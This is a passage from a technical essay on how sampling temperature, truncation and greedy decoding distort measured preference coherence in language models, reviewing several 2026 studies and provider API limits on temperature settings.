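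A triad without a cycle can still fail the triangle inequality. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which is above the limit of 2. At T = 2 the sum is 1.95, which passes. Triads that meet the moderate standard pass at every temperature. The inequality requires C's win rate against A to be no more than the sum of B's against A and C's against B, and the moderate standard already requires it to be no more than the larger of those two. All other triads pass above some temperature and fail below it, although those without a cycle pass again under fully greedy decoding.

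Song and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The average number of passes rose from 25.2 out of 30 at T = 0.2 to 28.1 at T = 2. They correctly warn that this is probably a mathematical consequence of shares moving towards 50%, rather than a gain in coherence. Base models passed the triangle test more often than instruction-tuned models (28.5 against 24.9) but met the weak standard less often (19.9 against 24.4), a combination that shares closer to 50% would produce. Gemma 3 27B passed only five or six tests at any temperature, possibly because its logit gaps are so large that even T = 2 barely moves its shares towards 50%.

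Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), commenting on another team's paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticize its index of intransitivity because it is not based on a model of choice. They recommend weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model instead. Both are well-founded tests for people, whose evaluations may fluctuate from moment to moment. But the randomness in a language model's single-token answers comes from the decoder, so passing these tests at T = 1 is not evidence that the model holds several consistent rankings. The mixture model makes more sense when a language model reasons before answering, because different reasoning could lead to different rankings.

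### Decisiveness, repeat agreement and fit

Repeat agreement is the chance that two answers to the same question match. If one option has a share of p, both answers favor it with probability p² and both favor the other with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Pseudo-R² compares a fitted model's log-likelihood with that of a coin flip. A value of 0 means that the model predicts no better than the coin, and 1 means that it predicts every answer with certainty. The table shows what happens to a preference that is 70/30 at T = 1, assuming the fitted model has exactly the right probability:

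| Temperature | Leading share | Repeat agreement | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 73.8% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 70% | 58.0% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 60.4% | 52.2% | 0.03 |

The fitted model is perfect in every row, so a low pseudo-R² can result from noisy answers alone. In their portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster report fits of 0.89 to 0.98 for open-weight models and 0.43 to 0.89 for closed ones. The open-weight figures are ordinary R² values for logits, which don't depend on temperature. The closed-model figures are pseudo-R² values for answers sampled at T = 1 and would rise at a lower temperature. The gap between the two groups is therefore not evidence that the utility function describes closed models less well.

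### Six indices from the portfolio experiment

Before estimating risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster scored each model on six indices, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

| Index | Definition | Depends on T? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability that the answer is a valid label | Yes |
| Reflexivity | With two identical portfolios, twice the share of the less popular label | Yes |
| Monotonicity | How often a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the more likely choice | No |
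| Transitivity | When A leads B and B leads C, how often A also leads C | No |
| Continuity | How often the preference crosses indifference as a portfolio changes gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better | No |
| Independence | How little the odds between two portfolios change when a third, clearly worse one joins the menu | Yes |

Independence is short for independence of irrelevant alternatives. If D is the change in the logit gap between the two original portfolios, the index is

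I = 2 / [1 + exp(|D| / T)]

Reflexivity has the same form, with D replaced by the logit gap between the labels of two identical portfolios. All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other results, at T = 1, were:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
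| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
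| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The perfect continuity scores are weak evidence of smooth preferences. The test uses paths whose endpoints the model already ranks on opposite sides of the reference portfolio, so the preference has to reverse somewhere along the path. A sudden jump between two neighboring points would also pass.

Gemma 4 has the worst independence score, 0.122, which for a single menu corresponds to a shift of 2.7 logits. With the same logits, the score would be about 0.41 at T = 2 and 0.01 at T = 0.5. These conversions are approximate for a whole experiment because the published figures are averages over many menus, but the score rises with temperature for every menu.

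Even at a fixed temperature, the index penalizes models with large logit gaps. Llama 3.1 8B has the best independence score, 0.920, which corresponds to a shift of only 0.16 logits. But its small κ means that its logits also respond far less to returns. Dividing each model's shift by its κ converts the shift to percentage points of expected return. On that scale, adding the irrelevant option moves Llama by about 4 points and Gemma 4, which has the worst score, by about 1.8.

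Buchanan and Foster found that the index also fell when they trained Llama 3.1 8B towards larger values of κ. It was 0.948 at κ = 1, 0.857 at κ = 2 and 0.496 at κ = 4. They suggest that a larger κ makes the model reassess the original options when a third one appears. Part of the fall is a change of scale, because quadrupling every logit gap would alone have lowered the index to about 0.80. The rest suggests a real increase in sensitivity to the extra option, although the result for each κ comes from a single training run.

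The paper also says that independence and reflexivity vary together strongly across models, but their correlation in the table is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 9B, for example, has one of the best reflexivity scores and one of the worst independence scores.

The paper's appendix has a better measure of position bias. It counts how often the same label leads in both orders of a pair, which uses only signs and so doesn't depend on temperature. In the seven open-weight models, the same label never led in both orders when one portfolio was clearly better, but it did in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs with equal estimated utility. Position bias therefore affects choices between different portfolios, contrary to the paper's main text.

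Transitivity doesn't depend on temperature either, but it does depend on wording. A more neutral version of the question lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 0.986 to 0.890. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest score in the main table, 0.857, although the paper's text gives the bottom of the range as 0.957. Haiku's score comes from 25 sampled answers per question rather than from logits, so some of its cycles may be due to sampling error.

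### Cycles from sampling noise

A statistic that doesn't depend on temperature when the probabilities are exact can still depend on it when a researcher estimates them from a few answers. If the true split is 55/45 at T = 1, the majority of eleven answers favors the less likely option about 37% of the time. At T = 0.2, the split becomes 73/27 and the error rate falls to about 5%.

These errors create cycles. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C and each pair splits 55/45 in the right direction. If e is the chance that a pair's majority is wrong, a cycle appears when only the A-C result is wrong, or when it is the only one that is right:

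(1 − e)² e + e² (1 − e) = e (1 − e)

The cycle rate is 23% at T = 1, nearly the 25% that coin flips would produce, and 4.5% at T = 0.2. A study could therefore report a fivefold drop in cycles after changing only the temperature.

Lowering the temperature also makes real cycles easier to detect. If the three 55/45 preferences form a cycle, taking the majority of eleven answers for each comparison shows it 30% of the time at T = 1 and 86% of the time at T = 0.2. Colder sampling also takes fewer answers to find which option leads in a single prompt, where reaching a 5% error rate at T = 1 would take roughly 270. However, it is a mistake to treat a lower cycle count as greater coherence, or to compare counts from studies that used different temperatures.

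Sampling noise also lowers independence scores. Even when a third option has no effect, the index averages about 0.85 instead of 1 if each of the two log odds is estimated from fifty answers to an evenly split question.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, compares the observed share of cycles with two simulations that use the same pairs and the same number of answers per pair. One simulation flips fair coins, and the other draws answers from a Bradley-Terry model with the fitted strengths. The second gives the share of cycles expected from a consistent ranking plus noise, so only an excess over that share is evidence of intransitivity. This comparison requires answers sampled with the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Greedy answers lack that noise, so a language model could produce fewer cycles than expected for that reason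 alone.

### What truncation and greedy decoding do

Truncation and greedy decoding never remove the leading answer, so they preserve majorities within a single prompt. Their effects on the other statistics are larger:

| Statistic | Truncation | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance, weak transitivity | No change | No change |
| Moderate and strong transitivity | Can hide violations | Same verdict as weak transitivity |
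| Fixed-threshold transitivity, triangle inequality | Can hide or create violations | Same verdict as weak transitivity |
| Decisiveness, repeat agreement | Rise, to 100% where an answer disappears | 100% |
| Log-likelihood, pseudo-R² | Rise, sometimes with no finite best fit | Approach 0 and 1 if one ranking fits every choice |
| Completeness | Usually rises | 0 or 1 for each prompt |
| Reflexivity | 0 where a label disappears | 0, unless the labels tie exactly |
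| Independence | Undefined where an option disappears | Undefined |

Truncation hides violations of the strong standard by raising different shares to 100%, which makes them equal. It can also make a triad fail the triangle inequality, which requires the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A to sum to no more than 2. Suppose A leads B by 1 logit, B leads C by 1 logit and A leads C by 0.9. At T = 0.7 without truncation, the sum is 1.83, so the triad passes. Top-p 0.8, applied after temperature, removes the minority answer from the two pairs with larger gaps but not from the third. The sum rises to 2.22, so the triad fails.

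Top-p can make a model's choices violate independence even when its untruncated probabilities satisfy it exactly. Suppose that at T = 1 the model splits 82/18 between A and B, and that adding a third option takes 5% of the probability without changing the odds between them. With two options, top-p 0.8 removes B because A alone exceeds 80%. With three, A has only 77.9%, so top-p keeps B and drops the third option, and the split is 82/18 again. Adding the third option therefore changes the measured odds of A over B from infinite to 4.6 to 1.

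A perfect consistency score under greedy decoding can carry very little information about preference strength. As a validity check, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* repeats each film comparison ten times at temperature 0 and requires an average consistency of at least 95%. It accurately labels this check item-level determinism. A model that puts one film ahead by a hundredth of a logit would pass as easily as one with a strong preference. The study's comparison of rankings across question wordings is more informative, because rewording can change the logits.

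A model that answers "A" to everything scores even better. Its repeat agreement is 100% and all its answers are valid. After pooling over both orders, every pair is 50/50, which meets the weak, moderate and strong standards because ties count as passes. The triangle sums are all 1.5, below 2, so a researcher could report perfect transitivity for a model with no preferences among the options. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by scoring only triads in which the first two comparisons have a clear direction.

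### The coherence measures in Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues base their claim that larger models have more coherent values mainly on three measures. As models get larger, their average confidence rises, the probability of a preference cycle falls (to below 1% for the largest), and a fitted utility function predicts their choices more accurately. All three would also improve if a model kept the same preference ordering but its logit gaps doubled, which has the same effect as halving the temperature.

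Average confidence is the clearest case because it is the decisiveness statistic. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as a proxy for completeness, meaning that the model has a preference between any two outcomes. They acknowledge that confident preferences could still be arranged at random, so they also measure cycles. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" for the probability of a valid label, so a model that splits every pair 50/50 gets a perfect score on their measure but the lowest possible average confidence.

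The paper describes its cycle measure as the probability of cycles in sampled preferences. If a triad has a consistent ranking and each pair splits 70/30 at T = 1, drawing one answer per pair produces a cycle 21% of the time. This falls to 13% at T = 0.5 and 1.4% at T = 0.2. Taking the majority of several answers per pair reduces the noise but doesn't remove it for close pairs.

Temperature can also change measured accuracy, because the researchers label each pair by whichever outcome is ahead in only twenty answers. If they had exact probabilities, temperature would not change the labels. For a preference that is 55/45 at T = 1, twenty answers favor the wrong outcome 25% of the time and tie another 16% of the time, so even a perfect utility function would fail to match many of the labels. At T = 0.2, fewer than 1% of the labels would be wrong and fewer than 2% tied, so measured accuracy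 would rise with no change in the model's values.

The low cycle rate is still evidence that the largest models have well-ordered preferences. If a model had strong but randomly arranged preferences, about 25% of its triads would be cycles, the same as if it chose by coin flip. A rate below 1% requires preferences that are both decisive and well ordered, and no temperature setting can create that order from random logit gaps.

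The trend with size is harder to interpret. Small models may have less consistent orderings, or their orderings may be just as consistent but have smaller logit gaps. In the portfolio experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.994 on transitivity when Buchanan and Foster read its logits, almost the same as the 70B version's 1.000. Yet on a pair that the 8B model splits 53/47, its sampled answers would look close to random. A small model can therefore have a consistent ordering that is hard to see in its sampled answers. This doesn't settle the question for *Utility Engineering*, because portfolios described by two numbers are much easier to rank than 500 unrelated outcomes.

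Eighteen of the 23 models in *Utility Engineering* have public weights, so researchers could test the two explanations by counting cycles in the logits. They could also set each model's temperature so that all the models have the same average confidence, then compare cycle rates and accuracy. If larger models still had fewer cycles and higher accuracy, decisiveness alone could not explain the difference.

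## What temperature sweeps have found

A temperature sweep repeats the same experiment at several temperatures and compares the results. In theory, halving the temperature for single-token answers doubles every log odds and leaves the favorite unchanged. Real experiments may not follow this prediction, because they pool results across different orderings of the options, let models reason, and run on providers' software. Most published sweeps report that temperature makes little difference, but they mainly test whether the options keep the same preference ranking, which they would even if every preference became twice as strong.

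### Correlations ignore a change of scale

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures and compared the fitted means. The Pearson correlations were above 0.99 for both models. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so multiplying one set by a positive number doesn't change it.

Suppose a Bradley-Terry fit gives four outcomes these utilities at two temperatures:

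| Outcome | Utility at T = 1 | Utility at T = 0.5 | Share against outcome 1, T = 1 | Share against outcome 1, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 75% | 90% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 88% | 98% |

The correlation between the two sets of utilities is exactly 1, although every preference has doubled in strength. Spearman's coefficient, which compares only ranks, is also 1. To detect the change, a researcher would have to regress one set on the other and look at the slope, which is 2 here.

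With the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues use, even this slope could fail to show the change, because a fit could account for a lower temperature by shrinking the standard deviations without changing the means. A fair comparison would use either the difference between two means divided by their combined standard deviation, or the predicted shares.

A correlation above 0.99 still means that the relative spacing of the outcomes stayed nearly the same, which is evidence against the kind of large reversals that pooling over orders or wordings can cause. But it is weaker evidence about spacing than it may appear. Replacing normally distributed utilities with their ranks discards all information about the size of the gaps, yet the ranks still have a correlation of about 0.98 with the original utilities.

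Mazeika and colleagues also varied the number of answers per prompt, and concluded that it affects preference estimates more than temperature does because GPT-4o's means were more sensitive to it. The comparison is uneven because collecting fewer answers adds random error to each utility, which lowers a correlation, while changing the temperature mostly rescales the utilities, which doesn't. A better test would have been to compare average confidence, their measure of how lopsided the choices are, across temperatures.

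### Rankings and tests that cancel out

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's preferences change when the choice is part of a larger task. The models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. They did so with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

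As a check, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B at five lower temperatures. They ran each comparison 20 times, except at temperature 0, where they ran it once.

| Temperature | Average rank correlation with T = 1 | Average change in rank, out of 15 | Significant differences from T = 1, out of 30 | Significant context effects, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.976 | 0.54 | 1 | not tested |
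| 0.2 | 0.992 | 0.22 | 3 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.22 | 1 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.993 | 0.20 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.993 | 0.21 | 3 | 26 |
| 1.0 | – | – | – | 22 |

The rankings are clearly stable, but ranks don't measure preference strength, so the second and third columns would look much the same even if the choices had become more lopsided.

The fourth column comes from a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test of individual choices. In total, 8 of the 150 comparisons with T = 1 were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. But the test adds up signed differences over all 105 pairs of countries. It works well when a new condition favors the same side in most pairs, but a general sharpening of preferences largely cancels out. Suppose the first-named country wins 70% of the time in one pair and 30% in another. If halving the temperature has the effect that the algebra predicts, these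 shares become 84.5% and 15.5%, and the changes of +14.5 and −14.5 points sum to zero.

Before running the test, Trhlik and colleagues also discard decisions that change when the two countries swap places, which leaves about 80% of trials. The share discarded at each temperature would have been a more useful statistic. If lowering the temperature makes choices more decisive, it should also reduce these reversals, unless a strong position bias causes them.

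Only the last column hints at a change in strength. It counts how often two writing contexts gave significantly different choices, and the count was higher at all four lower temperatures than at T = 1. Sharper preferences could cause this increase. For example, if an option leads by 0.5 logits in one context and 1 logit in another, the difference between its shares of choices in the two contexts, measured in standard errors, is 65% larger at T = 0.5 than at T = 1, and about 50% larger at T = 0.2 than at T = 1.

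This is weak evidence, because paraphrasing the prompts without changing the temperature raised the count from 22 to 31, as large a change as any in the temperature sweep. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that temperature adds sampling noise but leaves the qualitative pattern intact. That is reasonable for rankings, but the abstract's broader comparison of context and temperature relies on a sweep of one model in the country experiment. The paper's other main experiment, which fits utilities to 50 outcomes, had no temperature sweep.

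Trhlik and colleagues ran the experiment both with reasoning and with single-token answers, but the temperature sweep used the reasoning version. This further limits what the sweep can show about preference strength, because with reasoning the final share need not follow the rescaling formula.

### Eleven models and a second temperature

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) checked rank stability on a larger scale in *GYROval*. Their benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options that represent opposite cultural values, either sacred and secular or obedient and emancipative. A model's score on each scale is the proportion of its answers that are secular or emancipative. They ran eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 Max and several Russian systems, at temperature 0 and again at the temperature each vendor recommends, mostly with 30 answers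 per scenario. Two of the Russian systems, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical results at temperature 0, so they may be the same model.

None of the 22 comparisons between the two temperatures (eleven models on two scales) showed a significant difference. The rank correlation between temperatures was 0.966 on the obedient–emancipative scale and 0.989 on the sacred–secular scale. The rankings shifted more when the language or the model's assigned role changed than when the temperature did.

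These rank correlations compare models with one another, so they would be high whether every model became more decisive at temperature 0 or none did. The significance test uses actual choice shares, but like the test in the country experiment, it checks for a shift in one direction. Lowering the temperature shifts scenarios in different directions, raising a 70% secular share but reducing a 30% share.

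The two movements don't cancel if most scenarios lean the same way. Didenko and colleagues cite Miller (2024), who warns that greedy decoding can bias an average for this reason. If a model's probabilities of giving the secular answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average score is 50% at both T = 1 and T = 0. If each probability is instead common in proportion to its size, the average is 67% at T = 1 and 75% at T = 0. Models in this benchmark lean towards the secular and emancipative options, so a large sharpening effect should have raised many scores.

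The absence of significant differences is some evidence against a large effect of temperature, but the test isn't very sensitive. In the same study, switching from English to Russian moved scores by an average of 2.9 points on one scale and 3.6 on the other, far more than the 0.13 points that rerunning an unchanged prompt could explain. None of those differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the test could easily have missed a temperature effect of similar size.

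The logit gaps may also have been too large for temperature to make much difference. If an option leads by 5 logits, the model picks it 99.3% of the time at T = 1 and every time at T = 0. At temperature 0, the median model repeated its usual answer about 99.5% of the time, but greedy decoding should produce this result, so it doesn't show how large the gaps are. Agreement near 99% at the recommended temperatures would suggest strong preferences at those settings, while agreement near 60% would mean that temperature had changed preference strength considerably without changing the average scores.

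Position bias could also keep scores stable. The benchmark showed the options in a fixed order, and the secular or emancipative answer came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify. A model that strongly favoured the second option would score high at both temperatures. A pilot with both orders found no substantial effect, but its size and details are missing from the study's records.

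### Shares that barely move at low temperature

Some sweeps have used outcome measures that respond to preference strength. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, tested whether GPT-4.1 could predict which visual designs people prefer. They used 29 preference tests from an online research platform, with 2,073 human participants and 78 tasks. Their main simulation set temperature and top-p to 1. They then lowered one setting at a time to 0.2.

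One of their measures was normalized entropy, which is 0 if all the answers go to one option and 1 if they are evenly spread:

| Source of the choices | Entropy | Tasks where choices differed significantly from people's |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-4.1, T = 1, top-p 1 | 0.93 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, T = 0.2, top-p 1 | 0.94 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1, T = 1, top-p 0.2 | 0.94 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1, T = 1, top-p 1, one simulated person at a time | 0.28 | 91% |

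Lowering the temperature and top-p to 0.2 did not reduce the entropy of 0.93, which corresponds to a split of about 65/35 on a two-option question. If the model gave each answer separately as a single token, the lower temperature should have turned this split into 96/4, with an entropy of about 0.26, and the lower top-p should have removed the minority answer, reducing the entropy to zero.

This is probably because, in the first three simulations, GPT-4.1 received a description of a varied population and wrote 20 people's answers in one output, rather than answering separately for each person. The most likely text can then be a list with 13 votes for one design and 7 for the other. Similarly, a model asked at temperature 0 to write 20 coin flips would probably still produce a mix of heads and tails.

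The last row of the table supports this explanation. When Kuric and colleagues simulated each person in a separate conversation, the entropy fell to 0.28, equivalent to a 95/5 split, even at T = 1. The variety in the other simulations therefore came from asking the model to write a varied group of answers, rather than from random sampling. Kuric and colleagues didn't try a low temperature with one person per conversation, which would have been a better test of whether temperature changes preference strength.

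There are other reasons why a lower temperature might leave overall shares almost unchanged. A researcher can often distinguish between them by sending exactly the same prompt repeatedly and measuring how often two answers agree. The following examples compare T = 1 with T = 0.2, assuming single-token answers and no position bias:

| Situation | Overall share for option X | Agreement between repeats |
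|---|---|---|
| One prompt with a 70/30 split, and the setting works | 70% → 98.6% | 58% → 97% |
| 70% of personas favor X by 3 logits and 30% favor Y by 3 | 68% → 70% | 91% → 100% |
| X leads by 5 logits | 99.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 100% |
| The provider ignores the setting and the split is 70/30 | 70% → 70% | 58% → 58% |

In the second row, most of the variety comes from differences between the personas, so lowering the temperature makes each persona more consistent but hardly changes the total variety. A researcher who records only the total would conclude that temperature has no effect, although each persona's log odds have increased fivefold. In the last row, agreement stays at the same middling level, which is a sign that the temperature setting may not have reached the decoder. This check doesn't work for answers written in batches, because a model could repeat the same list of 20 mixed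 answers every time.

Simulated surveys often have the opposite problem, with answers that are too uniform to begin with. Kuric and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and colleagues (2024), in which the model gave the same answer to some questions whichever group it was simulating. The survey simulation by Abels and colleagues also produced less variety than real respondents. Raising the temperature adds variety, but often not enough. The human choices in the design study had the same entropy as a 72/28 split. For a single-token answer, turning a 95/5 split into 72/28 requires a temperature of about 3.1, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2, which gives 81/19. Starting from 99.9/0.1, the required temperature is 7.3.

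Even if an available temperature is high enough to match the human spread, the match doesn't mean that the model holds each view as strongly as people do. Disagreement in a human survey mostly comes from different people giving different answers, while raising the temperature makes each simulated person less consistent. Both can produce the same overall share of each answer. Asking every simulated person the same question twice would show the difference, since real respondents are usually much more consistent with themselves than with one another.

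### A direct estimate of strength

The sweep that tests strength most directly is by Helzner (2026), in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*. It measures how sharply a model's choices favor the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by how likely the chooser thinks it is. If E_i is the expected utility of option i, the probability of choosing it is

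P(i) = exp(α E_i) / Σ_j exp(α E_j)

The sensitivity parameter α has the same role as κ/T in the earlier sections, so halving the temperature should double α for a single-token choice with fixed logits and a correct utility function.

Helzner asked GPT-4o to choose which insurance claim to send for investigation. The model first wrote a short assessment of each claim, then received a small set of these assessments and chose one claim. In one problem, the candidates were a sports injury, a burst pipe with photographs that didn't match the story, hail damage, and a $60,000 theft with no forced entry and broken cameras. At temperature 0, GPT-4o chose the theft in all three orders tested.

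The study used 100 such problems, built from 30 claims, and presented each problem in three orders. The model made 300 choices at each of five temperatures, or 1,500 in total, with no missing answers. To estimate expected utilities, Helzner used a text-embedding model to convert each written assessment into numbers, then reduced these to 32 features. In 20 tests on simulated data of the same size, the method recovered α with an average error within about 10%, so it should detect a large change.

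A second study repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's API allows temperatures only up to 1, so the range was narrower:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Change in α per unit of temperature | −31 | −3.6 |
| 90% credible interval | −66 to −8 | −54 to 39 |
| Probability that the overall slope is negative | 0.99 | 0.56 |
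| Probability that α falls at every step | 0.12 | below 0.01 |

There is strong evidence that GPT-4o's choices became less sharp as the temperature rose. The change from one temperature to the next is less clear, because α was almost the same at 0.3 and 0.7. If temperature only divided fixed logits, α should have fallen by 57% between these two settings.

One reason for a smaller effect is that α also reflects errors in the utility model. If 32 features don't capture everything that affects the choices, some choices will look random even under greedy decoding. Suppose these errors add as much noise as sampling at T = 1. The variances add up, so α would fall by only about 14% between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, by 29% between 0 and 1, and by 45% between 0 and 1.5. Such errors would also help explain why α is finite at temperature 0, although Helzner's prior for α, which makes very large values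 unlikely, contributes too.

The Claude results are much less certain. The median estimates of α were about 74, 55, 77, 74 and 57 in order of increasing temperature. Helzner interprets the variation as noise around a roughly flat line, which is consistent with the data, but so is a substantial decline. The credible interval for Claude's slope includes −31, the estimate for GPT-4o. A slope that steep would lower α from 74 at T = 0 to 43 at T = 1. The estimated probability that GPT-4o's slope is steeper than Claude's is 0.82, which suggests a difference between the models but falls well short of establishing one.

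Claude's high α values may also have made a change harder to detect. Helzner's prior put 90% of its probability between 5.5 and 67, and three of Claude's five medians are above that range. When a model almost always chooses the option with the highest estimated utility, doubling α hardly changes the predicted choices, so 300 answers can't determine α precisely. The prior then has more influence and tends to pull very large estimates down.

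Comparing the slopes in absolute terms is also a problem because a fall of 31 is a much larger proportional change for a model that starts at 50 than for one that starts at 100. Taking the logarithm of α would solve this, and Helzner has proposed a model that does so and fits all the temperatures together. That model would also account for the use of the same 30 claims at every temperature, which the separate fits ignore. If temperature only rescales fixed logits, a plot of log α against log T for temperatures above 0 should have a slope of −1. Checking for that slope would be a sharper test than checking whether α declines at all.

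The main weakness of both studies is that temperature affected the written assessments as well as the final choice. At a higher temperature, GPT-4o may have described the same claim less accurately or less consistently, which would change the logits in the final step. Helzner acknowledges that the estimates describe the whole two-stage process. The GPT-4o result therefore shows that a higher temperature made the overall procedure less sensitive to expected utility, but not how much of the change came from sampling the final choice. A simple fix would be to generate the assessments once and vary the temperature only for the final choice.

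Few sweeps have measured preference strength directly, and their results don't follow the simple rule closely. In Kireyev's hotel experiment, for example, raising the temperature shrank one model's price coefficient but enlarged another's.

### Whether the results apply to newer models

Most of these sweeps tested old models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 from 2025. The GYROval panel is somewhat newer, but none of the sweeps includes a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026. Trhlik and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their main experiment, and Kuric and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, but neither team varied the temperature for these models.

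The formula for single-token answers holds regardless of a model's age, but the size of the effect could be quite different in newer models. If the trend towards more lopsided choices that Mazeika and colleagues found has continued, temperature will have less visible effect on many pairs. Newer models are also more likely to reason before answering, and the formula doesn't cover answers given after reasoning.

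A researcher could test a current model fairly cheaply with reasoning turned off, provided its API accepts temperature settings. The test could use 100 pairs of closely matched options and collect 50 single-letter answers for each pair in each order, at T = 1 and again at T = 0.5. That is 20,000 answers, about a ninth of what *Utility Engineering* collected per model. After correcting each pair for position bias, the researcher could regress the log odds at T = 0.5 on those at T = 1. The slope should be close to 2, or slightly less because of sampling error. A slope near 1 would suggest that the temperature setting had no effect.

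## What the provider's system does to the draw

Researchers can vary the temperature only if the API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model) accepts a temperature setting. By late 2026, the APIs for the most capable commercial models had stopped accepting one. Providers also control other parts of the draw, including the source of its random numbers and how their servers group requests.

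### What a researcher can still set

Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or a later model sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the same restriction for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5. In August, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library dropped the three settings. Python users now need an earlier version of the library or a hand-written request to vary the temperature of older Claude models that still allow it.

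Google made a similar change with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These two models accept requests that contain the settings, but the settings have no effect. Google says later generations will return an error.

OpenAI tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities when a model reasons before answering. For its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, *Using GPT-6.2* says to leave these out and to replace a reasoning effort of "none" with "low". For the slightly older GPT-6 family, *Using GPT-6* says to leave them out only when reasoning effort is not "none". Three models in that family support "none", which implies that they still accept a temperature and return token probabilities when reasoning is off.

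| Models | Custom temperature or top-p | Direct answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Error | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Error | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Error | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Lowest level Google lists is "minimal" |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Accepted with reasoning off | Yes |
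| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not supported | No |

OpenAI's restriction began earlier than the other two. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried a temperature of 0.1 with GPT-5 nano received the message "Only the default (1) value is supported." Another thread there, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, although some users still obtained them from GPT-5.1.

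A temperature sweep is therefore impossible on the leading models but still feasible on some smaller ones, where it would be cheap. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens, so 20,000 single-letter answers to prompts of 150 tokens would cost about 30 cents.

OpenAI also offers a Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to return answers in a fixed format and takes up to 400 questions per request. It could suit forced choices, but the changelog doesn't specify whether the system samples each answer or takes the most likely one. A researcher would need to know this before using repeated answers to estimate choice shares.

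None of the three companies explains in these documents why it removed the settings. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through prompts instead, and adds that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Google suggests writing explicit rules into the system instruction to make answers more consistent. This may be good advice for someone building a product, but prompting can't replace temperature in an experiment, because a new instruction changes the logits by an unknown amount instead of dividing them by a known number.

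Watermarking is one possible reason Anthropic removed the sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from several older models may not reliably carry the company's watermark if a request uses non-default settings. But Anthropic first removed the settings four months before it announced the watermark, and it has not connected the two.

### Unknown defaults and ignored settings

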